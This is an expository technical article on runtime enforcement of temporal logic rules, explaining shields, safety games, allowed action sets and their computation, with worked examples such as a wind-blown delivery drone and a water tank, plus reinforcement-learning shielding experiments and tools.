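# Runtime Enforcement of Temporal Logic Specifications: Shields, Sets of Allowed Actions, and What an Empty Set Means

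## Background: models, temporal logic and enforcement at run time

Runtime enforcement keeps a system within written rules by checking its actions while it runs and intervening when necessary. Many such rules concern the order of events, such as "never enter the red zone", "send no messages after reading a private file" and "reach the depot eventually". Engineers commonly write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The enforcer sits between an agent (a controller, a learned policy, a program) and its environment. At each step it works out an *allowed set*, the actions it will permit. Researchers call an enforcer a *shield* if it limits or replaces an agent's actions in this way.

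*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid where buildings fill cells 5A and 5B and a southwest wind can push the drone off course. On an ordinary step, the drone's controller proposes a move and the enforcer checks whether it is in the allowed set. If it is, the drone makes the move. If not, the enforcer blocks it or substitutes another. The example considers two moves from cell 4A. Moving north leads to 4B, or to 5B if the wind catches the drone, and moving east leads to 5A or 5B. Either move can hit a building, so the allowed set is empty while the drone is still in the air. Whether anyone could have ruled this out beforehand, and what the drone should do now, depends on exactly what the model contains and what the rule requires.

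### States, actions and an opponent

The usual model is a *transition system with actions*. In the version that Gao, Abate and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis*, use, it consists of a set of states, a set $U$ of actions, a relation listing which state can follow which under each action, some initial states, and a labelling that attaches to every state the basic facts true there ("at a building", "at the target"). Most of what follows rests on one piece of notation:

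$$\mathsf{Post}(x,u) = \{x' \mid x \xrightarrow{u} x'\}$$

This is the set of states that may follow state $x$ under action $u$. For the drone, $\mathsf{Post}(\text{4A}, \text{north}) = \{\text{4B}, \text{5B}\}$.

The number of states need not be finite. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is a vehicle whose position obeys $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in each of two directions. There $\mathsf{Post}(x,u)$ is a square of side 0.2 centred on $x+u$, and it contains infinitely many points. (A warning about vocabulary: Gao and colleagues call an action "admissible" at $x$ whenever $\mathsf{Post}(x,u)$ is non-empty, that is, whenever the model defines the action there at all. North is admissible at 4A in this sense. It is not allowed. Other papers use "admissible" for the allowed set itself.)

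When $\mathsf{Post}(x,u)$ holds several states, the agent picks $u$, but the *environment*, such as wind, another vehicle or a user, determines the successor. The model may attach probabilities to the successors. To get a guarantee that holds whatever happens, we ignore these probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent that may pick the worst successor every time. This gives a two-player game in which the agent needs an action $u$ such that *for every* $x'$ in $\mathsf{Post}(x,u)$ it can go on meeting the rule from $x'$. The states from which it can guarantee the rule in this way form the *winning region*, and a shield for a safety rule keeps the agent inside that region. Koenighofer and colleagues concede that the worst-case view may be overly conservative, since it gives unlikely successors the same weight as likely ones.

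An enforcer has to look more than one step ahead. From cell 3A, flying east takes the drone to 4A or 4B, and neither is a building. An enforcer that checked only whether the next cell was a building would therefore let the drone go east, and the drone might end up in 4A, where no action can be permitted. Computing an allowed set means solving a game because the set must account for everything the environment could do afterwards.

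The order of moves also matters. The drone chooses a direction before the wind acts. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) studies hardware controllers, where the environment moves first by sending an input signal and the system then chooses its output. The player who moves second knows more, so some rules are achievable in one order but not in the other.

### Temporal logic

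Amir Pnueli proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) in 1977 for verifying programs. LTL formulas express rules about a single run of a system, meaning an infinite sequence of states $x_0x_1x_2\ldots$. The logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | Holds at a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, $\Box p$ | $p$ is true now and at every later step | The drone never touches a building: $\Box\neg\textit{collision}$ |
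| eventually, $\Diamond p$ | $p$ is true now or at some later step | The parcel arrives: $\Diamond\textit{delivered}$ |
| next, $\bigcirc p$ | $p$ is true at the following step | A low-battery warning means turning back one step later: $\Box(\textit{warning} \rightarrow \bigcirc\textit{returning})$ |
| until, $p \,\mathsf{U}\, q$ | $q$ becomes true now or later, and $p$ is true at every step before that | The drone stays grounded until clearance comes: $\textit{grounded} \,\mathsf{U}\, \textit{clearance}$ |

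Until requires its second condition to hold eventually, which is easy to overlook. If clearance never comes, $\textit{grounded} \,\mathsf{U}\, \textit{clearance}$ is false, even if the drone stays grounded forever. A variant, *weak until*, drops this requirement, so staying grounded forever satisfies it.

The operators nest, and their order changes the meaning. $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often, while $\Diamond\Box p$ means that from some point on $p$ is always true. Gao and colleagues illustrate $\Box\Diamond$ with a traffic light that cycles through its colours, may go dark at any moment, and restarts at red after repair. Every run of this model satisfies $\Box\Diamond(\textit{green} \vee \textit{dark})$, because the light keeps either reaching green or going dark. No run satisfies $\Diamond\Box\textit{dark}$, because a dark light always turns red at the next step.

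Real runs end, so LTL needs a convention for finite runs. One option is to repeat the last state forever, as *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does for programs that terminate, and the other is to define the operators directly on finite sequences. The two conventions mostly agree but can differ at the final step. If the last state repeats, $\bigcirc p$ is true there whenever $p$ is, while the usual finite-run definition makes $\bigcirc p$ false because there is no next state. Under either convention, an "eventually" requirement that has not been met by the end of the run is permanently violated.

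Timed versions add clocks. *Signal temporal logic* works on real-valued signals, takes inequalities such as $\textit{altitude} > 20$ as its basic facts, and attaches a time window to each operator, so that $\Diamond_{[0,30]}\textit{delivered}$ requires delivery within thirty minutes if the clock counts minutes. Many versions also return a number measuring by how much a signal satisfies or violates the formula. Adding the time window moves the delivery rule across the most important division in the subject, from liveness properties, which no finite run can violate, to safety properties, whose violations can always be detected after a finite time.

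### Safety and liveness

A property $P$ is the set of infinite runs that are acceptable. A *safety property* rules out some bad event, and a *liveness property* requires some good event. Alpern and Schneider defined this distinction formally.

- $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into $P$. Once the drone has hit the wall, nothing it does later repairs $\Box\neg\textit{collision}$.
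- $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in $P$. However long the parcel has been on its way, it might still arrive.

A violation of a safety property always happens at a definite step, which an enforcer has to prevent. An agent can violate a liveness property by putting off a required event forever, so no single step is the violation. Tasks that an agent must eventually complete therefore need separate treatment.

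Adding a deadline can turn a property that is not a safety property into one that is. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, a computer security paper from 2000, gives the example of a rule that nobody is forever denied a shared resource. This is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end. The rule "no denial lasts longer than a fixed maximum waiting time" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed as soon as the limit passes. For the same reason, "reach the target" becomes a safety property when "within 30 minutes" is added.

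Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, $p \,\mathsf{U}\, q$ combines a safety part ($p$ must not fail before $q$ comes) with a liveness part ($q$ must come). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the set of runs whose finite beginnings can all be continued into $P$. This is a safety property that includes $P$. Let $L$ contain every run that is in $P$ or outside $\bar P$. If a finite beginning can be continued into $P$, it can be continued into $L$, because $L$ includes $P$. If it cannot, all its continuations lie outside $\bar P$ and are therefore in $L$. Hence $L$ is a liveness property, and the runs in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are exactly those of $P$.

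These definitions range over all sequences of states, including sequences that no physical system could follow. They allow a drone with a flat battery to appear at the customer's door in the next state, so $\Diamond\textit{delivered}$ counts as pure liveness. In any sensible model of the drone, a flat battery in mid-route makes delivery impossible. A shield can therefore help with a liveness property by blocking moves after which the property can no longer be satisfied in the model. For the same reason, a rule that no finite run violates under these definitions can still leave an agent with an empty allowed set.

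### Satisfiable and realizable

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one run meets it. It is *realizable* if the agent has a way of choosing its actions that meets the formula whatever the environment does. A formula with only one input and one output can be satisfiable but not realizable. For example, suppose the environment sets a request signal $r$ at every step and the agent sets a grant signal $g$. The formula $\Box(g \leftrightarrow \bigcirc r)$ requires the agent to grant at each step exactly when a request comes at the next step.

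- It is satisfiable: if $r$ and $g$ stay false forever, the formula holds.
- It is not realizable: the system must fix $g$ before the next $r$ exists, and the environment can then choose the opposite value.

Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, says this sort of specification "requires clairvoyance". He distinguishes it from an inconsistent specification, such as $g \wedge \neg g$, which no run can satisfy.

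His other example is closer to what goes wrong in practice. An arbiter shares one resource between two clients. It must never serve both at once, and it must eventually answer each client's request. This ordinary-sounding specification is unrealizable because a client that has received the resource may never give it back. We can fix this by adding an assumption about the environment that clients release the resource. Many enforcement guarantees depend on an assumption of this kind and no longer hold if it is false.

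The drone in cell 4A is in the same situation. If the wind stays calm, it can fly north to 4B safely, but no move is safe against every wind. In a game against the worst case, an empty allowed set means that the agent cannot guarantee safety, though it may still avoid a crash.

### Checking, monitoring and enforcing

A temporal rule can be applied in three ways. In *model checking*, a tool examines every run of a model before deployment and either confirms that the rule holds or produces a counterexample. This can be computationally infeasible for a complex design, and it doesn't help with a component whose internals the user cannot inspect. *Monitoring*, also known as runtime verification, checks only the current run and reports whether it has broken the rule. It scales well because it considers a single run, but by itself it changes nothing. *Enforcement* watches the current run and also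 intervenes in it.

Bloem and colleagues give an example small enough to write out in full. A controller sets the lights where a highway crosses a farm road. Both roads may never have green together. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both must have red. And green may not jump from one road to the other without a step at which both are red. These rules give the following allowed sets:

| Lights at the previous step | No emergency vehicle | Emergency vehicle approaching |
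|---|---|---|
| Both red | both red, highway green, farm road green | both red |
| Highway green | both red, highway green | both red |
| Farm road green | both red, farm road green | both red |

Suppose the controller has a bug and turns both lights green. A monitor would log the event, whereas a shield would replace the output with one from the table before it reaches the lamps. The shield otherwise leaves the controller alone, which preserves as much as possible of what the controller does well, such as traffic flow, timing and synchronisation with other crossings. The allowed set depends on the previous step as well as the current input, so the shield needs memory. The set is never empty, because "both red" appears in every cell, so the shield always has a harmless action available. The drone in the wind does not always have one, and much of the difficulty of enforcement depends on whether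 a system does.

Some enforcers halt the program, while others suppress actions, insert them, or delay them until they are known to be harmless. None of these methods suits a traffic light, which has to show something at every instant. A shield for such a system must correct the output within the same step. For agents that learn by trial and reward, Koenighofer and colleagues distinguish *post-shielding*, where the shield replaces a bad action after the agent has chosen it, from *pre-shielding*, where the shield first gives the agent the set of allowed actions to choose from. Gao and colleagues also want a set of acceptable actions, so that a human operator who shares control with an automatic system still has something to decide. A control law that returns such a set is *set-valued feedback*, and they compute theirs from a *temporal logic tree*, a structure of state sets built from the formula.

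### Origins

Runtime enforcement of temporal logic specifications draws on several lines of work, the oldest of which is reactive synthesis. In the 1960s Alonzo Church asked for a procedure that takes a specification of a circuit's inputs and outputs and either builds a circuit that meets it or reports that none exists. In 1969 Michael Rabin solved the problem with automata on infinite trees, and Büchi and Landweber solved it with infinite games. According to Pnueli, researchers around 1981 still assumed that any satisfiable specification was realizable, which is true only if the environment cooperates. By 1989 he and Roni Rosner had solved the problem for LTL with an adversarial environment and shown that its worst-case complexity is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. That result discouraged work on synthesis for a long time.

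Control engineers arrived at a similar game by studying factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes systems that move from event to event (a part arrives, a machine breaks down) and separates the uncontrolled system, the *plant*, from the feedback that restrains it. A supervisor in their theory can disable some events but not others. For example, it can stop a machine from starting a job but not from breaking down. Computing a supervisor for rules of the form $\Box p$ takes only linear time, which is one reason why work on shields concentrates on safety.

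Monitors that halt a program come from security research. Schneider showed that monitors which watch a program's steps and terminate it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, and he described such monitors as automata. One such automaton forbids sending messages after a file read. It tracks whether a read has happened, and after a read it has no transition for "send". The automaton rejects a run when its set of current states becomes empty, which means that the program has just attempted a forbidden step. An empty set of allowed actions, by contrast, means that no permitted step remains.

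In 2015 Bloem and colleagues combined synthesis with enforcement and introduced shields for hardware. Full synthesis needs a complete specification of the design, which can be as hard to write as the design is to build. For a shield, it is enough to specify the handful of properties that must never fail, and the same shield can be used with any design that has the same inputs and outputs. Researchers soon applied shields to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to try actions to learn and some of those actions are dangerous.

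## How a shield is computed from a specification

Shields for learning agents mostly follow the construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It takes a safety rule in temporal logic and a rough model of the environment and produces a table of sets of allowed actions. The paper's running example is small enough to solve by hand.

The example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second; while it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the controller must also keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, so an agent has to learn by trial when to fill the tank. The safety rules, on the other hand, are known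 from the start. With one step per second they read:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Box(\textit{level}>0)\ \wedge\ \Box(\textit{level}<100)\\
\wedge\ &\Box\big((\textit{open}\wedge\bigcirc\textit{close})\rightarrow(\bigcirc\bigcirc\textit{close}\wedge\bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\textit{close})\big)\\
\wedge\ &\Box\big((\textit{close}\wedge\bigcirc\textit{open})\rightarrow(\bigcirc\bigcirc\textit{open}\wedge\bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\textit{open})\big)
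\end{aligned}$$

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, three seconds in all. The third line requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for the same time.

### From the formula to a game

The first step turns the formula into a *safety automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action at each step. It enters an error state exactly when a run breaks the rule. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi published a translation from LTL safety formulas to such automata in 2001. The tank's automaton has six states besides the error state, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has kept that setting for one second, two, or at least three. Checking the level requires no memory, because the automaton moves to the error state as soon as the level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres.

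The second step describes the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that it is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is a transition system with actions where every successor has a probability and every step earns a reward. The shield needs only an abstraction of the MDP in which everything the real environment can do is also possible. For the tank, it is enough to divide the level into 100 one-litre bands. An open valve raises the level by 0 to 2 litres per second (inflow of 1 to 2 minus outflow of 0 to 1), and a closed valve lowers it by 0 to 1. The abstraction omits the heater because it is irrelevant to the rules.

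The third step combines the two automata into a *safety game*. Each state of the game is a pair, one state from each automaton, so the tank example has 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for "the rule is broken" and one for "the tank has done something that the abstraction rules out", for a total of 602. The lattermost state counts as a win for the agent. In each round, the environment picks the next observation and then the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches the state where the rule is broken.

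### Solving the game by deleting actions

Let $F$ be the set of game states in which the agent has not yet lost. The winning region is what is left of $F$ after repeated shrinking:

$$W_0 = F,\qquad W_{i+1} = \{x\in W_i \mid \text{there is an action } u \text{ with } \mathsf{Post}(x,u)\subseteq W_i\}$$

Here $u$ ranges over the actions that the model defines at $x$. The set $W_1$ contains the states from which the agent can be sure of one more safe step, $W_2$ those from which it can be sure of two, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before, and there are only finitely many states, so at some point the sequence stops changing. The set at which it stops is the winning region $W$, and the allowed set at a state $x$ of $W$ is

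$$A(x) = \{u \mid \mathsf{Post}(x,u)\subseteq W\}.$$

(Alshiekh and colleagues write this as $\{a \mid \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$, where $g$ is the game state, $l$ the observation that the environment has just revealed and $\delta$ the transition function. If we treat the pair of $g$ and $l$ as the state $x$, the two definitions agree.)

A state drops out of the sequence exactly when no action passes the test, which leaves its allowed set empty. Each step of the computation therefore depends on which allowed sets are empty. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes this explicit. For an ordinary rule about states, it works as follows.

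1. At every state, keep the actions whose possible successors all satisfy the rule.
2. Put every state that has no action left into a *conflict set*.
3. Take a state out of the conflict set. Go to each of its predecessors and delete every action that may lead to the state.
4. If a deletion removes a predecessor's last action, put that predecessor into the conflict set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the conflict set is empty.

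The algorithm terminates because it can delete each action at each state only once. If the initial state has no actions left at the end, no shield can guarantee the rule from there. In the delivery drone example, cell 4A enters the conflict set in step 2, and step 3 then deletes "east" at cell 3A.

The same procedure explains the limits on the tank's valve. Suppose we count in whole litres, the valve has been open for two seconds, and the level is 98. The agent may not close the valve yet, and another second of inflow could bring the level to 100. No action is left, so this state goes into the conflict set, as does the same state with the level at 99.

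Now suppose that the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96. It has to stay open, and a second later the tank could be at 98 with the valve open for two seconds, which is a conflict. Deleting "open" leaves nothing, so this state joins the conflict set too, as does level 97. (Levels 98 and 99 joined in step 2, since the next second could overflow the tank.)

One step further back, the valve has been closed for a while and the level is 94. Opening it could lead to level 96 with the valve open for one second, so the algorithm deletes "open". The allowed set still contains "close", so it isn't empty and the deletions spread no further. If the agent opens the valve at level 93, the level rises to at most 95, then 97, then 99, when the agent may close the valve again. The highest level at which the agent may open the valve is therefore 93, which is 99 minus the 6 litres that can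 flow in over three seconds at 2 litres per second.

Near the bottom, closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which it can lose up to 3 litres. Once the valve is open it must stay open until the level reaches 4. Carried through for every level and valve setting, the deletions leave this table:

| Valve setting so far | Allowed set | Levels with an empty allowed set |
|---|---|---|
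| Closed for 3 seconds or more | open at level 1; open or close from 2 to 93; close from 94 to 99 | none |
| Open for 1 second | open | 96 to 99 |
| Open for 2 seconds | open | 98 and 99 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | open from 1 to 3; open or close from 4 to 97; close at 98 and 99 | none |
| Closed for 1 second | close | 1 and 2 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | close | 1 |

Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds, 93 and 4. Only nine of the 594 combinations with a level between 1 and 99 are losing, and the shield keeps the tank out of all nine.

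### Why there is a most permissive shield

Researchers want a shield to show *minimal interference*, because a shield that dictated every move could keep the tank safe but would leave the agent nothing to learn. Cano and colleagues define this to mean that a shield intervenes only against actions after which the agent could no longer guarantee the rule.

The allowed sets $A(x)$ have this property. They are safe because every allowed action leads from $W$ back into $W$, which contains no state where the rule is broken. They are also never empty inside $W$, so an agent that starts there always has a move. No safe shield could allow more. If the agent takes an action $u$ outside $A(x)$, the environment can move to some state outside $W$. That state dropped out of the sequence in some round $i$, which means that every action there has a possible successor that dropped out earlier. By always choosing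 such a successor, the environment forces a violation within $i$ steps, so any shield that permits $u$ can fail.

An agent restricted by this single table can therefore still follow any policy that is guaranteed to be safe. Game theorists call the table the *maximally permissive winning strategy*. Its existence depends on violations happening after finitely many steps. A liveness rule, such as one requiring the drone to eventually deliver its parcel, may have no maximally permissive strategy. Waiting any fixed number of steps and then delivering satisfies the rule, but a table that permits all of these waits also permits waiting forever, which breaks it.

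The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. For each action that the shield blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous than this MDP. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at level 94 would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it. Making the shield more permissive requires a more accurate model.

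### Before or after the agent

The same table can serve a pre-shield, which shows the agent $A(x)$, and a post-shield, which replaces any chosen action outside $A(x)$ with one from the set. Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer pick the replacement arbitrarily, as long as it is fixed in advance. Cano and colleagues point out that synthesis is the same for both kinds. The pre-shield and post-shield differ in what they require of the learning algorithm and how they affect it.

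A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have such "masked" versions, and that the learner then makes the final choice among safe actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, because the agent needs no information about the shield. However, overwriting actions can slow exploration and credit a reward to an action that the agent never took.

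Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single action. The shield executes the first allowed action on the list, and chooses an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. The agent can also learn about several actions in one step. If it submits three and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for all three and for the action the shield executed.

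When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the training process can record a punishment for the blocked action, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. Alternatively, it can credit the blocked action with the reward that the replacement earned. An unsafe action can then look as good as the safe one that replaced it, and the best policy the agent finds may include unsafe choices. Punishments make this less likely, but they don't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. With pre-shielding, the agent never tries the masked actions, so it learns nothing about them. In all these cases, safety is guaranteed only while the agent and the shield run together, so the shield has to stay on after training.

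### Does the agent still learn?

On convergence there is a proof. The environment and the shield together form a new MDP, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state and in which the forbidden actions are missing. An algorithm that provably converges on every MDP must converge on this one too. Alshiekh and colleagues attach two conditions:

- The agent must be able to see the shield's state. For the tank, this means seeing how long the valve has kept its setting as well as the level. The condition falls away for simple rules that need no memory, provided that the agent's observation already determines the state of the abstraction.
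- When a post-shield has to replace an action, it must choose the replacement from a probability distribution that stays the same over time. If the distribution changed during training, there would be no fixed MDP to converge on.

The agent converges to the best policy within the allowed sets, which may receive less reward than the best policy overall. The theorem also gives no convergence guarantee for algorithms that lack a convergence proof of their own. Deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of actions with a neural network, generally lack such a proof, and two of the experiments use them.

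The experiments compare learning with and without a shield on small tasks. In the 2018 version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues added a maze modelled on Pac-Man.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards; the shielded agent tended to learn faster |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | The agent found the optimal path only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for blocked ones |
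| Car driving round a block | 2 seconds | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training; the shielded car never crashed |
| Water tank | under 1 second | Both agents found an optimal policy; the shielded one took much less time |
| Pac-Man maze with a ghost | under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on |

In the 9 × 9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained an agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield. It never earned as much reward as the other agents. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and prevented it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The violations disappeared and the score stayed about the same. The agent received only the screen pixels, whereas the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator.

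Koenighofer and colleagues ran a similar test with two delivery drones and modelled the second as trying to hit the first. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and converged much faster than the unshielded agent, which reached a similar reward only after many collisions.

The proof predicts no violations when the model is right, and in the grid worlds the researchers had an exact model. The faster learning is more informative, but the comparison is unequal because the shielded agent is given information that the other has to learn by crashing. Koenighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can slow learning, because visits to unsafe states may help an agent to generalise and a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. These experiments are good evidence for shielding where somebody can write down a model of the danger, but they don't show how often that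 is possible.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Whether a position is safe often depends on how the system got there. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked, but not if moving fast. Cano and colleagues study rules about discrete derivatives, the differences between successive positions $s_t$. With one time unit per step, the speed is $s_t - s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is $s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}$. The next derivative, *jerk*, is the change in acceleration and affects comfort and the risk of injury. A rule of order $k$ limits the $k$-th derivative and perhaps lower ones. Whether it holds at a given step depends only on the last $k+1$ positions.

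Suppose a car can reduce its speed by at most one cell per step and has just moved four cells. It will move at least three more, then two, then one. If it has fewer than six free cells ahead, it cannot avoid a collision, even though its current position is harmless. The shield can detect this only if it stores the car's position from the previous step.

The straightforward solution treats every sequence of $k+1$ positions as a state and solves an ordinary safety game. Cano and colleagues show that sequences of $k$ positions are enough, because the possible next position is the last entry. Their deletion procedure runs on these histories and initially allows every action on histories too short to evaluate the rule. It takes time proportional to at most $|S|^{k+1}\cdot|U|$, where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $|U|$ the number of actions. If each position has at most $B$ neighbours that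 the car can reach or come from in one step, the bound falls to $|S|\cdot B^k\cdot|U|$.

They also prove that in general no shield can work with less memory. For every $k\geq 2$, they construct a game in which the environment reveals one bit before the play passes through a corridor of $k-1$ identical cells. At the end, the agent has to reproduce the bit, which is now exactly $k$ steps back. A shield that stores the last $k$ positions can get it right. If it stores only $k-1$, they are all corridor cells, so the shield must fail for one of the bit's two values.

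In practice, rules often come in layers, such as avoiding the wall, keeping to the speed limit and not braking too hard. Cano and colleagues use this in an *iterative* method that solves the game for positions first, then for speeds, then for accelerations, and at each stage drops every history that lost at the stage before. They prove that the result is exactly the same shield. The results below are for four of their ten test cases, run on a laptop with a time limit of 60 seconds and a car on a two-dimensional grid.

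| Grid | Limits on | Histories of $k+1$ | Histories of $k$ | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 × 41 | three derivatives | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 471 × 121 | four derivatives | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 541 × 121 | four derivatives | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 541 × 121, faster car and looser limits | four derivatives | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s |

The two faster methods also used less memory. In the case where the straightforward method used the most, 4.7 gigabytes, the iterative method used about 130 megabytes. The gains depend on how many candidates the lower layers rule out. In the second and third rows, they removed almost 90 percent of the candidates at each later stage for which Cano and colleagues report a figure. In the last row they removed none, and no method finished in time. The iterative method was slightly slower than the direct one in two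 of the ten cases. It pruned nothing in one of these and nothing before the last stage in the other. A grid of 541 by 121 has only about 65,000 positions, so these problems are hard because of the number of histories.

### Cost and current tools

Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of its graph, as Koenighofer and colleagues note, so the difficulty is how large the graph gets. The product construction multiplies the number of states in the rule's automaton by the number in the abstraction, and the abstraction grows exponentially with the number of quantities it tracks. Adding a second independent tank would turn the 100 levels into 10,000 pairs of levels.

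How the designer describes the state can matter more than computing power. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, present a tool that divides a continuous state space into rectangular cells and solves the game on those. In one of their examples, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Describing the ball by height and velocity took 1.43 million cells and 218 seconds. Describing it by energy and velocity took 1,300 cells and 5 seconds. Randomness adds to the cost as well: a voltage converter with only 136,800 cells took 1,430 seconds, because its actions have widely varying outcomes and the tool ran 20 simulations from every sampled state. (The tool estimates by simulation which cells can follow which, so its shields come with statistical evidence and not a proof.)

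A finished shield also has to fit on the device that runs it. Neighbouring cells usually have the same allowed set, so Brorholt and colleagues merge those that do into larger rectangles, without changing what the shield permits. This reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions and the converter's 136,800 to 571.

Tempest computes shields for probabilistic environments, but until recently users had to run it from the command line, parse its output, and connect it to their own Python code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces TempestPy, a Python library that removes these steps. The user supplies a model and a safety property. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and a wrapper around the learning environment then masks or replaces unsafe actions. For a family of grid worlds, its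 companion MiniGridSafe generates the model automatically.

In one test, an agent had to cross a grid patrolled by an adversary, under a shield that tolerated no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times the adversary caught it rose steadily throughout training.

Outside such grid worlds, somebody still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer regard as the main remaining obstacle. The model's size is another obstacle. Their tool lists every state individually, which they say restricts it to small state spaces, and they plan to move to symbolic methods that handle whole sets of states at once. But Koenighofer and colleagues write that the best shielding approaches cope with environments of billions of states. Both statements are probably true, because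 an environment can be far larger than the model needed for safety. The model for a drone's shield can omit the temperature and the address on the parcel, but it must include the wind and any other aircraft that might hit the drone, and each of those multiplies the number of states.

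## Set-valued feedback for continuous systems

The shields described so far are tables with one entry per state. A car's position, heading and speed vary continuously, so building a shield for a car requires either dividing the state space into finitely many cells, as Brorholt and colleagues did for their bouncing ball, or computing with whole regions at once.

Cells have other drawbacks besides their exponentially growing number. Gao and colleagues note that a guarantee requires a proof that the finite model matches the real system, and that many constructions can supply one only for well-behaved systems, typically those with *incremental stability*. In such systems, two runs with the same inputs draw together even if they start apart. Cars don't have this property, because two cars that start with slightly different headings and keep their wheels straight drive ever further apart. The designer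 also has to know the whole specification beforehand, because each new rule requires building a new automaton and solving a new game. In *pyspect*, Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues (2025) write that automaton-based methods still struggle with continuous dynamics, changing specifications, and applications that need a set of inputs rather than a single policy.

A set is useful whenever somebody else should make the final choice. That may be a driver, a neural network that has learned to drive smoothly, or an optimiser looking for the input that burns the least fuel. A common arrangement is a post-shield that takes the proposed input, $u_{\text{ref}}$, and applies the nearest one in the allowed set $A$:

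$$u^* = \arg\min_{u\in A}\ \|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|$$

If $A$ is empty, the problem has no solution.

### Building a temporal logic tree

Gao and colleagues compute with regions by turning the formula into a *temporal logic tree*. Its nodes alternate between sets of states and operators, and both the root and the leaves are sets. They first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to basic facts, and then build the tree from the innermost parts outwards:

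- A basic fact becomes the set of states where it is true.
- "And" becomes the intersection of two sets, and "or" their union.
- "Next $\varphi$" becomes the set of states from which some input sends every possible successor into the set for $\varphi$.
- "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$" becomes a *controlled reachable set* $\mathcal{R}^c(\Omega_1,\Omega_2)$, where $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are the sets for the two parts. From these states the agent can bring the system into $\Omega_2$ whatever the disturbance does, and keep it in $\Omega_1$ until then.
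- "Always $\varphi$" becomes the largest *robust controlled invariant set* $\mathcal{RCI}(\Omega)$, the largest part of $\Omega$ in which the agent can keep the system forever.

The last two require an iteration. For the controlled reachable set it is

$$Q_0=\Omega_2,\qquad Q_{k+1}=\{x\in\Omega_1 \mid \exists u:\ \mathsf{Post}(x,u)\subseteq Q_k\}\cup Q_k,$$

and for the invariant set

$$Q_0=\Omega,\qquad Q_{k+1}=\{x\in Q_k \mid \exists u:\ \mathsf{Post}(x,u)\subseteq Q_k\}.$$

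In both cases $u$ ranges over the inputs that the model defines at $x$, and the result is the limit of the sequence. The first sequence starts at the target and grows, because each round adds the states one step further away. The second starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and shrinks. This second iteration is the same one that produced the winning region of a finite safety game.

With infinitely many states, the sequences that compute the reachable set and the invariant set may never finish. If an engineer stops the first one early, the reachable set will be missing some states, but every state in it is correct. Stopping the second one early leaves states in the invariant set that a later round would have deleted, so a shield built on it could fail.

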